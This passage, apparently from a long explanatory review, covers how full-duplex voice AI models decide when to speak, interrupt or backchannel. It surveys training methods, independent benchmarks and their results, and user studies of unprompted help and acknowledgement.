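| Lychee-FD | 85.3% → 95.9% | 50.5% → 12.8% | 1 of 40 dialogues → none |
| MiniCPM-o | 16.5% → 81.3% | 10.0% → 0.3% | None → none |
| BayLing | 76.0% → 95.7% | 79.5% → 22.4% | 40 of 40 → none |
| Freeze-Omni | 11.7% → 26.0% | 37.6% → 9.1% | None → none |

Both kinds of error fell in all four models, which means the models got better at telling interruptions from backchannels. A model that just became more likely to stop would have done better on interruptions and worse on backchannels. Ordinary GRPO mostly made models better at one and worse at the other.

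It also had a stranger effect on Lychee-FD, which then spoke in all 40 silences, for an average of 46 of the 100 seconds. Many of its remarks answered things the user hadn't said. In one dialogue, it offered to say more about fast food nine times. GRPO had spread the credit for each result over every choice in the attempt, including choices about when to start talking, which the reward wasn't designed to evaluate. When Hu and colleagues limited the credit to choices made while the model was speaking, the problem disappeared.

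Forty silences of 100 seconds add up to 67 minutes without a false start. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be as high as about one every 18 minutes, which is still better than the one in ten minutes worked out above. But staying silent after a finished answer is easier than staying silent while a storyteller pauses for a drink. A reminder that the user had asked for would also count as a fault in this test, so a developer who wants proactive interjections can't simply train a model to pass it.

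Some of the advantage over GRPO may have come from the set-up. Hu and colleagues did not tune GRPO separately, and because it made 16 attempts at each example, it trained on far fewer different examples. They also did not check the content of the models' output.

The reward teaches a model how to respond when a user interrupts. To teach it when to interrupt in the same way, a developer would need recordings in which someone had marked where the model should cut in, such as just after a speaker gives a wrong date, and similar moments where it should not, such as a joke or a slip that the speaker corrects. These labels are harder to produce than labels based on who was making sound, because they require judgements about meaning.

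The May announcement does not disclose how Thinking Machines taught its model when to speak, so it is unclear which of these methods the company used, if any. The announcement says the company trained the model from scratch and used synthetic speech to teach it to refuse dangerous requests, but does not mention recorded conversations, a symbol for silence or a reward for good timing.

### Inside the model or around it

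Thinking Machines Lab thinks this skill belongs in the model itself. Its announcement cites "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton argues that general methods that use growing computing power eventually overtake systems built around researchers' own knowledge. The company expects harnesses to be overtaken in the same way. If timing is part of the model, it should improve as the model grows and learns from more data, whereas a separate detector would not.

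This is a prediction, and the company has published results for only one size of interaction model. Its larger models were too slow for micro-turns, so greater size hurts the timing that the argument is about. Goedecke doubts that the fast model will hand the right tasks to the background model at the right time, and expects that the fast model may have to take back remarks when the better answer arrives. If checking a user's claim takes several seconds of reasoning, the correction will be late even though the timing is built in.

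Zhang disagrees with the company. She had already built an assistant that used OpenAI's GPT Realtime for conversation and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for other work. She tried five of the demonstrations on it.

In the animal-counting task, GPT Realtime surprised the tester by counting "deer" at the right moment, but it got the sheep, the coyote and the capybara wrong. Instead of repeating the posture test for the interjection task, she interrupted the assistant's suggestions for a trip to Tokyo to say that she didn't like street food or seafood. The assistant adjusted only when it could hear her clearly over its own voice. This tested user interruption, so it does not show whether the assistant could interject.

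Zhang's third test was simultaneous translation, with the assistant turning harsh remarks into language suitable for a human resources department. It did this well but needed her to pause. When she explicitly told it to translate simultaneously, it began to speak while she was still talking. In the fourth test, the assistant had to run a timer during a trivia game. It announced that time was up but then went on with the game because it had already queued more speech. In the last test, it looked up Uber's latest earnings, drew a chart and talked her through it. Zhang says it did this very well.

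Zhang concludes that a model with a good harness can give users the same experience, and that they have no reason to care how it works. Her results support this for the chart, which mostly required searching and drawing, but less so for timing. She writes that she was the one adapting to GPT Realtime, and the animal count, the most direct test of when to speak, went wrong on three of the four animals. The trivia failure is weaker evidence against her conclusion, since a programmer could presumably make the timer clear the queued speech.

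One person's test of her own system is weak evidence either way. Zhang does not say how many attempts she made, and she compared them with videos the company had selected. She also lists "GPT voice" among full-duplex models but blames GPT Realtime's failures on its voice activity detector, so it is not entirely clear which kind of system she was testing. OpenAI has since released GPT-Live, which is full-duplex.

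There is better evidence that a harness can do part of the work of deciding when to speak. In the results that Chen and colleagues reproduce, GPT-Realtime took the floor in only 1% of synthetic pauses and 12% of real ones, far less often than any of the full-duplex models listed. But it took about 1.5 seconds to answer a finished turn, compared with 0.44 seconds for Chen and colleagues' own model, and a system that waits longer before every reply will naturally interrupt less often.

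With Pan and colleagues' controller, LPS-TC, a harness can also do more than wait. The speech model Step-Audio 2 scored 0.24 for the timing of interruptions with a voice activity detector, and 0.56 when LPS-TC replaced the detector. LPS-TC also raised the score of Freeze-Omni, which is already full-duplex, from 0.32 to 0.52. However, complete systems using LPS-TC took 1.4 to 1.8 seconds to begin a reply, compared with the 0.40 seconds that Thinking Machines measured for its own model on different equipment.

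How much the timing component needs to understand depends on the reason for speaking. A small controller can detect from pitch, rhythm and a few words that a user has paused for a drink. To interrupt a user who wrongly says "eighteen ninety-nine", the system also needs the correct date. A fact-checking component in the harness could supply it, but that component would need to follow the whole conversation in real time, and so would do much of what an interaction model does.

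## What independent tests measure, and how current systems score

Thinking Machines Lab's headline result comes from Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5, a test that other people designed but the company ran itself. TML-Interaction-Small scored 77.8, and the best rival the company listed scored 54.3.

Lin, Kuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5*, set out to measure how voice models cope when someone talks over them. Their program asks the model a question in recorded speech. While the model is answering, the program plays one of 499 further recordings, which fall into four scenarios:

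- user interruption (200 recordings): the user breaks in with a new request, and the model should stop and deal with it
- user backchannel (99): the user says something like "yeah" or "mm-hmm", and the model should carry on
- talking to others (100): the user turns aside to speak to somebody else, such as their grandmother, and the model should carry on
- background speech (100): a stranger is talking some way off, and the model should carry on

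GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then reads a transcript of what the tested model said next and classifies it as answering the new speech, continuing what the model was already saying, expressing confusion or none of these. The program also measures how quickly the tested model stopped and how soon it spoke again.

Lin and colleagues tested five systems in 2025. The table shows how often each did the right thing, in per cent. The last column is a simple average of the other four.

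| System | User interruption | User backchannel | Talking to others | Background speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Sonic | 24 | 98 | 90 | 98 | 77.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Live | 33 | 93 | 99 | 30 | 63.8 |
| Freeze-Omni | 72 | 80 | 25 | 25 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o Realtime | 78 | 70 | 2 | 4 | 38.5 |
| Moshi | 50 | 6 | 19 | 7 | 20.5 |

Carrying on is right in three of the four scenarios, so a model that ignored every sound would average 75. Nova Sonic came close to doing that, handling only 24% of interruptions, yet its average is almost the same as the one Thinking Machines reported a year later. If the company averaged its results this way, its 77.8 could come from a model that gets about 78% right in every scenario, or from one that seldom lets its user break in. The published figure doesn't rule out the second, though it seems unlikely for a model built to listen while it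 talks. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) recommends reporting each behaviour separately, because a single score doesn't show why a system fails.

The older systems mostly did well at either stopping or continuing to talk, but not both. On average, GPT-4o Realtime stopped talking 0.23 seconds after an interruption began. It stopped just as quickly when the user spoke to somebody else, and it answered 91% of those remarks as if they were meant for it.

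### What the test leaves out

In all four scenarios the model is already speaking, so it cannot interrupt the user or give a backchannel. A model that never did either could score 100. The test measures how a model reacts to being talked over, which matters when a user wants to stop a voice assistant mid-sentence, but it gives no evidence about the behaviours that drew attention to the May announcement.

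The first version of Full-Duplex-Bench tests the model's backchannels on 55 recordings. According to Chen and colleagues, it compares how the backchannels are spread over each clip with a human reference. Neither version requires the model to interrupt. Xing, Ding and colleagues compared ten earlier benchmarks and found that only one tested whether a model speaks up unprompted, and only in part.

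The Decoder calls the test "FD-bench v1.5", but FD-Bench is a different benchmark by different researchers, and scores on the two are not comparable. Peng, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *FD-Bench*, generated 293 conversations in which a hurried user interrupts the assistant a total of 1,196 times, and played them to three open models. On the easiest set, the models started talking before the user had finished in 25% to 32% of requests, typically about two seconds too soon. Peng and colleagues count every such case as an error, so a model that interrupted to correct a wrong date would score lower.

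A model can also stop for an interruption, answer it, and still fail to take it into account. *EchoChain* (Modi, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that acknowledges a user's wish to avoid caffeine and then recommends a drink that contains it. The researchers interrupted four commercial voice models with information that should have changed the answer, and none passed more than half the time. In a comparison of 48 conversations, the models made 92 errors with the interruptions and 55 without them, so much of the difficulty came from having to revise an answer while giving it. The test overstates how often models fail this way in ordinary use, because the researchers built it from exchanges in which at least one model had appeared to fail.

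### The right words at the right time

In September 2026, Xing, Ding and colleagues published *DuplexAct-Bench*, a test of six behaviours that include interrupting, acknowledging and speaking up. It has 1,290 trials in English and Chinese, and they ran it on 12 systems. It tests each behaviour under up to three levels of instruction. At the first level, a profile written before the session sets out how the model should behave. At the second, the user makes the request aloud during the session. At the third, the model gets no instruction and has to work out what to do from the situation.

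For most behaviours, a trial counts as a success only if the model says something adequate at an acceptable time. The content must score at least 2.5 out of 5. GPT-4o reads a transcript and awards up to four points for doing what the situation required, following any instructions and fitting the conversation so far. Another AI judge awards up to one point for tone of voice. To pass on timing, an interruption must come after there is first a reason for it and before the user's recording ends.

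The table gives the best success rate that any system achieved, in per cent.

| Behaviour | Profile | Request during the session | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupting the user | 50.0 | 16.3 | 15.0 |
| Giving backchannels | 30.0 | 25.0 | 40.0 |
| Speaking up when nobody has just asked | 35.0 | Not tested | 8.8 |
| Staying silent when silence is called for | 88.8 | 80.0 | Not tested |
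| Stopping for a user interruption and answering it | Not tested | Not tested | 47.6 |
| Carrying on when the user is not interrupting | 96.3 | 20.0 (interpreting), 30.0 (singing) | 100.0 |

The middle column is closest to what Thinking Machines promised, because "Interrupt when I say something wrong" is a request made during a session. The best system, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni, followed such requests about one time in six. Models did better at following a written profile, perhaps because it applies from the start and the model does not have to pick it out of the conversation.

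Nemotron 3 VoiceChat scored the 50% for interrupting based on a profile, but it scored 0% when its profile called for silence. Only relevant interruptions counted, so indiscriminate talking alone doesn't explain the 50%. But a user who wants corrections also wants to finish the sentences that don't need correcting, and a model that can't stay quiet when instructed is unlikely to allow that.

OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2.1 had the best interruption content of any system, averaging 4.12 out of 5, yet its success rates were only 2.5%, 1.3% and 1.3%. That average means at least 60% of its responses must have reached the 2.5 needed to pass on content, so its low success rates were due almost entirely to timing. It seems to have made good corrections after the user had finished speaking, a delay that would be apparent from the recordings but not from the transcripts.

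Systems did even worse when they had to speak up with no instruction at all, for example when an alarm went off. Qwen3.5-Omni succeeded 8.8% of the time and the other eleven systems never did. All five systems that the researchers reached over the internet scored 0% even with a profile that called for the model to speak first, as one would expect if a harness waits for the user's voice before it runs the model.

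Instructions usually help, but not with backchannels. Raon-SpeechChat, an open model whose developers trained it with a special token for backchannels, reached 40% without being told to give any, and Moshi came second with 13.8%. But the trials without instructions use real conversations, while those with a profile draw on crosstalk, a Chinese form of comic dialogue in which one performer feeds the other short responses.

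### Doing something and following it through

*DuplexAct*, which appeared in October 2026, is a separate benchmark by other researchers, despite the similar name. It has 4,691 test cases, 54% of them from recordings of real conversations, meetings, interviews and customer service calls. The test cases cover eight actions: waiting, ignoring speech meant for others, taking a turn, backchannelling, stopping, holding the floor, recovering after an interruption, and interrupting. The researchers tested 14 models, but could test only ten of them on the last four actions, which require a live exchange.

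The researchers first score whether the model performed the action. If it did, they then score whether what the model did next was consistent with that action. An interruption, for instance, has to give the help or the warning that justified it.

The difference is clearest in interrupting. Each model had 400 opportunities to interrupt. In half, the user was struggling, for example to choose between several travel suggestions. In the other half, the user was describing something dangerous, such as typing an address into a car's navigation system while driving. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

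| Model | Interrupted | Gave the help or warning needed | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 270 | 0 | 0% |
| Raon-SpeechChat | 147 | 0 | 0% |
| BayLing-Duplex | 117 | 0 | 0% |
| Freeze-Omni | 102 | 20 | 5.0% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 39 | 7 | 1.8% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 35 | 3 | 0.8% |
| FLM-Audio | 11 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash-Realtime | 9 | 6 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 7 | 1 | 0.3% |
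| Grok Voice | 0 | None | 0% |

Moshi scored highest on the first stage by a wide margin, but none of its 270 interruptions helped the user. When the user was struggling, it typically interrupted about seven and a half seconds before the moment the researchers had marked as right, which suggests that it was talking over the user for no particular reason.

The four commercial models had 800 opportunities to warn someone about a danger. They interrupted 13 times, and none of those interruptions contained an adequate warning. Responses also counted as failures if they came in the last second of the user's speech or just after it, when a warning might still have been in time. Even so, these systems are far from the one imagined earlier, which shouts a warning about a tea towel near a gas flame.

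The commercial models did much better at reacting, but they showed no readiness to speak unprompted. All four stopped every time the user interrupted, and they stayed quiet through 89% to 99.8% of the stretches when they should have waited. When they resumed after an interruption, they made the change the user wanted in 79% to 90% of cases.

They rarely backchannelled either. Raon-SpeechChat gave a suitable backchannel in 31% of cases, Moshi in 6.2%, and no other model in more than 4%. Raon-SpeechChat expressed doubt, for example with "hmm?", in 19% of the cases that called for it, and no other model did so in more than 2%. If a model says "mm-hmm" but never "hmm?", users can't tell from its backchannels whether it has understood them. Even when Raon-SpeechChat gave the right signal, what it said later was consistent with that signal less than half the time.

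*DuplexAct* also shows how much Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5 can miss. When a user says a puzzled "hmm?" during a technical explanation, a model passes the older test if it keeps talking, but under *DuplexAct* it should also switch to simpler language. Across the models tested, 89% kept talking, but only 5.7% of those that did simplified the explanation. Results were similar when the user's "yeah, yeah" meant they had heard enough.

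### Which systems nobody outside has tested

Neither benchmark includes TML-Interaction-Small, and no outside test of it appears to have been published by early December 2026. The model may be far better at interrupting than any system in these tables. It scored 81.7 on CueSpeak, the company's own test of speaking on a verbal cue, but that score cannot be compared with Qwen3.5-Omni's 16.3% on requests to interrupt, because the recordings and scoring methods differ.

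The tables also leave out GPT-Live and Gemini 4 Live, the newest voice models from OpenAI and Google. *DuplexAct* tested the commercial models between 6 and 13 September, when OpenAI was just opening GPT-Live to developers. Both papers describe every system they tested as full-duplex, but Zhang found that GPT-Realtime relies on a voice activity detector. Its near-zero scores for interrupting therefore show the limits of that design and are a poor guide to what a commercial model that listens while it talks would do.

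### Judges, voices and users who always give way

All these tests depend on AI judges, and *DuplexAct* depends on one for almost everything. GPT-5.4 checked that the real recordings showed the intended action, wrote the artificial conversations, chose when to play the user's interruption, and judged whether the model had followed through. Any bias in how it identifies a helpful interruption would therefore affect both the test cases and the scores. Twenty students checked a tenth of the test cases, and a majority agreed with the action label in 97.9% of them, but they did not check the verdicts on the models' answers. They were also least sure about backchannels that express doubt, the kind that models handle worst. Modi and colleagues had people review every failure that their AI judge reported, which removes failures reported by mistake but does not catch any that the judge missed.

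Most judges also work from transcripts, so a judge such as GPT-4o cannot distinguish a friendly "okay" from a bored one, although users would notice the difference at once.

As far as sound goes, the use of synthetic speech need not matter much. Modi and colleagues had listeners compare cloned voices with recordings of the same actors. In 240 judgements, listeners preferred the clone 97 times and the human 92 times, and had no preference 51 times. The artificial voices in *DuplexAct* were less convincing, averaging 3.43 out of 5 for naturalness.

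The artificial users' behavior is a bigger problem. A recording cannot speed up in annoyance or trail off because the listener seems lost. In the *DuplexAct* interruption test, the program cuts off the user's speech as soon as the model takes the floor, so the simulated user always gives way. Schegloff showed that real people often resist interruption, but the test never requires the model to notice that the user has done so.

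According to *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems*, the recordings are also mostly in English and of telephone or video-call quality. The shortage of other languages is a serious gap because backchannelling varies so much between cultures. In *M3-DuplexBench*, Fukuda, Ando and colleagues (2026) tested models in several languages and found that the models' timing and answers differed between languages.

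### Marking an answer that has no single right moment

Backchannels are mostly optional, so there is no single correct moment for one. Benchmark builders have to decide which moments to accept, and that decision can affect scores more than the model does.

The two newest benchmarks for backchannels differ in how much they test timing. *DuplexAct* accepts a suitable backchannel at any point while the user is talking, so it tests whether the model gives one and hardly tests timing. Xing and colleagues divide each recording into one-second windows and mark those in which the human listener responded. For the real conversations, they also have three AI models mark places where a listener could have responded. They blur these marks so that near misses earn partial credit, then measure how closely the tested model's backchannels match them. A perfect match scores 1, and the highest average was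 Moshi's, at 0.108.

Asking AI models where a backchannel would fit is a sensible way to avoid marking a model down for backchanneling more than one particular human did. However, one of the three models used for this, MiniCPM-o 4.5, was also among the systems tested. Its own success rate in those trials was zero, even though it could apparently identify suitable moments in other people's conversations.

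Deadlines have an even larger effect. In one set of *DuplexAct* recordings, the model must begin its answer within half a second of the user finishing. In another, which includes a late change of plan, it has three seconds. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live succeeded in 0% of the first set and 96.5% of the second, so either figure alone would be a misleading measure of how well it takes turns. The test sets no deadline for stopping, so a model can pass without stopping promptly. Raon-SpeechChat passed 95.1% of those cases but typically kept talking for 5.2 seconds after the user broke in.

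*Decoupling Turn-Taking from Semantics* (2026) points out that the first Full-Duplex-Bench records a delay of zero whenever a model makes a sound before the user's turn ends, so a model that says "mm-hmm" near the end of a question can appear to have answered it instantly.

*DuplexAct* separates interruptions from backchannels by treating anything of three words or fewer as a backchannel, which would penalise good corrections for being short. If a user gave the wrong date for the Eiffel Tower and the model said only "Eighteen eighty-nine", it would get no credit for interrupting, but it would if it said "Sorry to interrupt, but I think it was actually 1889". A model that shouted "Watch out!" at a driver would also get no credit.

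Researchers have not yet agreed on one way to test these models, as *What Did I Just Say?* (2026) notes. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* calls for experiments that change what the user says and check whether the model's behaviour changes too, which no public benchmark it reviewed does. For example, a tester could record a matched pair of talks that differ only in the date given for the Eiffel Tower's opening, with the correct 1889 in the first and 1899 in the second. A good model would interrupt only the second. The tester would not have to specify exactly when the correction should come, and a model that interrupts at random, as Moshi seems to, would interrupt both.

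## What being interrupted or acknowledged by a machine does to people

Simulated users in benchmarks never lose their train of thought when a model interrupts them, and they never get annoyed and switch it off. Researchers have begun to measure how real people react when software helps, interrupts or acknowledges them, but these experiments used text chatbots, robots, an animated avatar, an earpiece and recorded voices in a simulated car, not TML-Interaction-Small. Thinking Machines' model could do better or worse than these systems, depending on how well it times its remarks.

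### Help that nobody requested

Programmers can benefit from unrequested help and still dislike it. In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave 65 students two 20-minute coding sessions. In one, they used an ordinary chatbot that answered questions. In the other, the assistant could also read their code and offer suggestions unasked, such as a bug fix.

Each student tried one of three versions of this assistant. The basic version waited at least 20 seconds between sets of three suggestions. A second version could also preview how a suggestion would change the student's code. The third could offer five suggestions after 5 seconds and had less guidance about what to suggest.

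| Version | Increase in tests passed, compared with the ordinary chatbot | Students who preferred it to the ordinary chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 18% | 90% |
| With previews | 12.1% | 80% |
| Frequent | 11.6% | 47% |

The frequent version improved the students' work about as much as the version with previews, but fewer than half of its users preferred it to the chatbot. Some called it distracting or annoying.

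The comparison favored all three assistants because they could see the student's code and the ordinary chatbot could not. Some of the improvement may have come from that access rather than from the unrequested suggestions.

*Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) describes a closer comparison of three versions of a programming assistant, all using the same model and basic instructions. Eighteen students each completed three programming tasks, one with each version. One version waited for requests. The other two sent messages or edited the code unasked, and one of those used a moving cursor to show what it was doing.

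The students took about 17 minutes per task, with no significant difference between versions, although a study of 18 people could easily miss a modest time saving. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the disruption at 1.56 for the version that waited, 3.78 for the unprompted version with the cursor and 4.61 for the one without it. They took about 19 seconds to make sense of each contribution from the unprompted versions, compared with 35 seconds for the version that waited.

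Students used 53% of the assistant's 398 interventions, ignored 35% and found 12% disruptive. The researchers had assumed that a student who stopped typing had attention to spare, but students said they were often thinking hard at those moments. They responded better after running their program, when they used 67% of the interventions. A voice model has the same problem when a user falls silent, because the user may still be thinking.

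Spoken help can improve performance without annoying people much. *LLAMAPIE* (Chen, Batchelder and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that whispers one to three words through a headset while its wearer talks to someone else. Fifteen people read for a few minutes about a topic such as DNA computing, then answered questions about it in conversation. They did this without help, with GPT-4o available on a web page, and with the whispering assistant.

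| | No help | Asking GPT-4o | Whispered help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37.0% | 88.9% | 86.7% |
| Average delay before answering | 3.3 seconds | 13.4 seconds | 4.9 seconds |
| Disruption to the conversation, out of 5 | Not rated | 4.73 | 2.4 |

The test conditions favoured the assistant. Someone had just asked a factual question, so the wearer clearly needed a fact, and the assistant could often supply it in two words. It also tried to speak during silences, and only the wearer could hear it. The experiment is therefore better evidence for something like what Thinking Machines' "Coach in your ear" video shows than for a model that corrects people aloud.

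In casual conversation, people may prefer a machine that speaks up more. *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (2025) describes a text chatbot that generates possible remarks during a conversation, rates how much reason it has to make each one, and posts a remark only if its rating passes a threshold. Twelve people, in pairs, chatted with three versions. Six liked the moderately talkative version best, four the one that talked constantly, and two the quietest. Seven named the quietest as the worst, and some thought it seemed uninterested.

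These numbers are very small, and the chatbot was meant for conversation, while the programming assistants were meant to help with work. Silence can make someone in a group chat seem bored, but it is welcome from a colleague sitting beside a person who is trying to think. A model that people use for both conversation and work will need to behave differently in each.

### Voices that choose their moment

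*When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) tested how much the timing of a voice matters. Forty-one people wearing virtual-reality headsets rode in a simulated driverless car while watching the road or using a phone. In one set of rides, a recorded voice announced every event immediately. In the other, it spoke immediately, waited 20 seconds or said nothing, depending on how important the event was and what the passenger was doing.

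Passengers felt much less interrupted by the selective voice, which is almost inevitable because it spoke less. It is more informative that they also rated its choices as more appropriate. They trusted both voices about equally, which suggests that a machine can leave some things unsaid without losing trust, at least over a one-hour session. But the researchers decided in advance when the selective voice would speak, so the experiment shows the value of good timing, not whether a model can achieve it.

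Adapting interruptions to the situation does not always help. *Comparing Perceptions of Static and Adaptive Proactive Speech Agents* (2024) reports an experiment that compared two versions of an agent that interrupted people during a task. One adjusted its speech to the urgency of the message and the difficulty of the task, as people do, and the other did not. The researchers expected people to find the adaptive version's interruptions better timed and more appropriate, but the results supported neither prediction.

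For an earlier experiment, Banerjee, Silva and colleagues built a mobile robot that estimated whether a person was interruptible before approaching them (*Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior*, 2018). People kept up their performance even when the robot interrupted them, but they thought better of the robot when it used those estimates. Along with the programming results, this suggests that people may resent interruptions even when their work doesn't measurably suffer. A company that measured only its users' output would miss that resentment until they stopped using the product.

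### Whether "mm-hmm" makes people feel heard

Backchannels alone seem to do little to make people feel that a machine is listening. In *A Robot That Listens*, Tran, Cha and Jeong (2025) had a robot ask people nine increasingly personal questions, from whether they would like to be famous to which relative's death would disturb them most. The researchers analysed the results of 60 people, 20 in each of three groups. For one group, the robot only asked the questions. For another, it also gave backchannels such as "uh-huh" or "oh no" while the person was speaking. For the third, it gave backchannels and also replied to each answer by paraphrasing it and acknowledging the feelings in it.

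The three groups rated the robot's attention to what they said at 2.45, 2.6 and 3.4 out of 4. The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance. Which group people were in accounted for about 27% of the variation in ratings, and this came from the higher ratings in the third group, which heard longer replies. The robot gave those replies after the person had finished speaking, so a turn-based assistant could give them too. But the researchers did not test the longer replies without backchannels, so the backchannels may still have contributed.

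Backchannels made people's faces far more expressive. The median score was about 44 out of 100 when the robot gave them, compared with 17 when it only asked questions. People can apparently respond to a listener's sounds without thinking that the listener is paying attention. The groups did not differ significantly in how empathetic they found the robot, how close they felt to it or how much they trusted it.

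People disclosed somewhat more when the robot responded more. They made a median of 249 utterances with the silent robot, 500 with backchannels, and 626 with backchannels and replies, but only the difference between 249 and 626 was statistically significant. Disclosure of information and feelings also trended upward, but direct comparisons between the groups found no significant differences.

In a study by Gedeus, Good and colleagues (2026, *TANDE*), 36 people aged 18 to 25 talked to an animated avatar about stressful events. Everyone tried three versions: one that stayed still while listening, one that nodded, and one that nodded and said "mhm". Neither the nodding nor the sound significantly affected rapport, perceived empathy or engagement. Fourteen people preferred the version that only nodded, twelve preferred the still one, and eight preferred the one that also said "mhm". The other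 two noticed no difference.

Thirteen people liked the avatar's "mhm", which one found reassuring, but fifteen disliked it or had mixed feelings. One said it felt like "constantly getting cut off", even though the avatar could not cut them off, because users pressed a button to start and end their turn. A machine can thus make people feel interrupted just by acknowledging them. Another participant found the sound synthetic because they knew it was not honest feedback. Critics made a similar objection to Google Duplex.

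The avatar said "mhm" about every seven seconds while the user was talking, whatever they had just said. A model that placed its acknowledgements well might do better, and the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. Some other studies had better results. According to *RESPOND* (2026), older adults became more engaged in sensitive screening conversations when the agent gave backchannels. In follow-up studies, people found agents that supported both interruptions and backchannels more natural and engaging than agents that took strict turns. Those studies changed both features at once, so it is unclear which one helped.

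Based on these results, developers have little reason to expect that adding "mm-hmm" will make users trust a model. The results are consistent with Bavelas's experiments with human listeners, in which storytellers needed reactions that matched the story.

### Who gets cut off by mistake

A model that misjudges pauses will do most harm to people who pause often or for a long time. In *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (2023), 36 of 59 people who stutter said voice assistants cut them off before they finished speaking. One said this made them feel rushed, which made their speech worse, so one interruption can cause the hesitations that lead to the next. Another, who often gets stuck on their own name, was used to people trying to speak for them and did not want an assistant that did the same.

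Suppose a model wrongly starts talking in 5% of the pauses within a turn. A user who pauses four times a minute will be interrupted about once every five minutes, while a user who pauses twenty times a minute will be interrupted about once a minute. The gap will be wider if the second user's pauses are longer and the model is more likely to mistake a long pause for the end of a turn. A developer who reports one average error rate for all users will not see this difference.

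That survey covered older assistants that relied on detecting the end of speech. The researchers greatly reduced the problem on their own recordings. A full-duplex model could do better because it can use the meaning of an unfinished sentence, but it could also do worse for people whose speech differs from the recordings it learned from.

People searching for a word in a second language may face a similar problem. The most encouraging evidence is Speak's report that a full-duplex model interrupted Speak's learners far less often. Speak gave only an average, so it is unclear whether the most hesitant learners benefited as much.

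Fluent speakers also pause when a question is hard. *Participant Perceptions of a Robotic Coach Conducting Positive Psychology Exercises* (2022) quotes several people who felt hurried or interrupted while thinking. The exercises depend on reflection, so a coach that moves on at the first pause defeats their purpose.

### The argument for unprompted correction

The argument that a model should correct people without waiting for a question has four premises:

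- People make mistakes that they do not notice.
- A correction is worth more early than late.
- The model can tell which mistakes to correct, and when.
- Corrections keep people involved in their work.

There is good evidence that people miss things. In the *Need Help?* experiment, students said the assistant pointed out problems they would not have known to ask about. On tasks where they had to build a system, 33% wrote their own tests when they had unprompted suggestions, compared with 13% with the ordinary chatbot. But a voice model will find fewer mistakes worth mentioning, because much of what people say is approximate, joking or soon corrected, whereas a program either passes a test or fails it.

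Some students also said that early suggestions saved them from reworking their code later. But unfinished work often looks wrong to anyone who does not know what comes next. In *Assistance or Disruption?*, a third of disruptions came while students were writing code they had already planned, and only 7% while they were looking for errors. The best time for a correction may be as soon as the person finishes a step, even if the model detected the mistake earlier.

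The weakest premise is that models can choose well, since even the best system in the independent tests failed to follow most spoken requests to interrupt. Newer models may be much better, but until outsiders test them, the argument is a better reason to build such models than to rely on them.

Thinking Machines hopes to keep people involved, but half of the students in *Assistance or Disruption?* came to rely on the assistant to write code and took on the role of reviewer. That assistant did the work for them, whereas a brief correction such as "check that date" leaves the work with the user. It is therefore more plausible that brief corrections keep people involved than that help in general does.

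### The argument for letting people think

The argument against interrupting also has several premises:

- People need time to think without interruption, including time to think aloud.
- A machine that may speak at any moment takes some of that time away.
- Help that comes too early replaces people's own thinking.
- People therefore have less control over their work.

The programmers stopped typing and the people being coached paused, which supports the first claim. But some people think better with a partner, and one student compared an unprompted assistant to a second set of eyes. Banerjee and colleagues found that people could be interrupted without doing worse. People seem to need the option of quiet more than constant quiet.

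A machine can take up attention even when it says nothing useful. One student in *Assistance or Disruption?* found it a little unclear whose turn it was. Showing a cursor made the assistant's actions easier to follow, but several students found the cursor distracting. A voice has no cursor, so the user gets no visual warning before a remark. But a model that speaks rarely and predictably might take up as little attention as a kitchen timer.

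An essay-writing experiment offers some evidence that early help displaces people's own thinking. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), some people could use a language model throughout the task and others only late in it. The late group's essays shared less wording with the model's answers. The researchers suggest that working alone first helped people develop their essays in their own words. But a writer can share wording with a model and still reason well. Help is also less likely to displace thinking when the model supplies a fact, such as the right date for the Eiffel Tower, than when it finishes users' sentences or suggests a conclusion while they are still weighing the evidence.

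Six of the programming students worried about losing control, and one said that "the more proactivity there was, the less ownership I felt". Four felt they could still steer the work, and one did not mind who had typed the code. Someone who asks a model to interrupt is also exercising control, as long as they can make it stop.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. The case for correcting a user is strongest when the mistake is factual and the user wants to know about it and has just finished a thought, while the case for staying silent is strongest when the user is still forming one. A model has to distinguish these situations, which is much easier if the user can tell it which one they are in.

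### Which controls help

Standing instructions about when to speak are usually clear enough for a person to follow. In *Instruct-FD* (2026), 11 people listened to conversations in which a model had such instructions. About every two seconds, they chose whether the model should listen, give a backchannel or interrupt, and they got 84% of these cases right. They got 98.5% right in simpler cases, where they decided whether the model should carry on after the user spoke over it. So when a model ignores most requests to interrupt, vague wording is probably not the main reason. But people misjudged about one in six of the harder cases, so even a very good model will sometimes misapply an instruction.

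Users also want to control how often a model speaks. Several students in the *Need Help?* experiment asked for a way to turn suggestions on and off or change their frequency. In the *Inner Thoughts* chatbot, frequency depended largely on a rating threshold. The moderately talkative version posted remarks rated above 3.59, and the quietest required 4.09. The researchers set these thresholds by trial and error, and users would probably have to set a slider the same way. Users also can't use a slider to ask to hear about wrong dates but not mispronounced names, so it works best alongside a standing instruction.

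Another control lets the model request a turn to speak instead of interrupting. *Jarvis* (2026) describes a voice agent that corrects false statements in online meetings. In one setting, it raises a hand on the screen and speaks only if the lead participant says "Go ahead, agent" within 60 seconds. Otherwise, it drops the correction. In tests, that participant made planned errors, such as saying that one group of users was about 10 times larger when the correct figure was 200. The researchers did not compare the settings in a controlled experiment, so their ratings can't establish that people prefer a raised hand.

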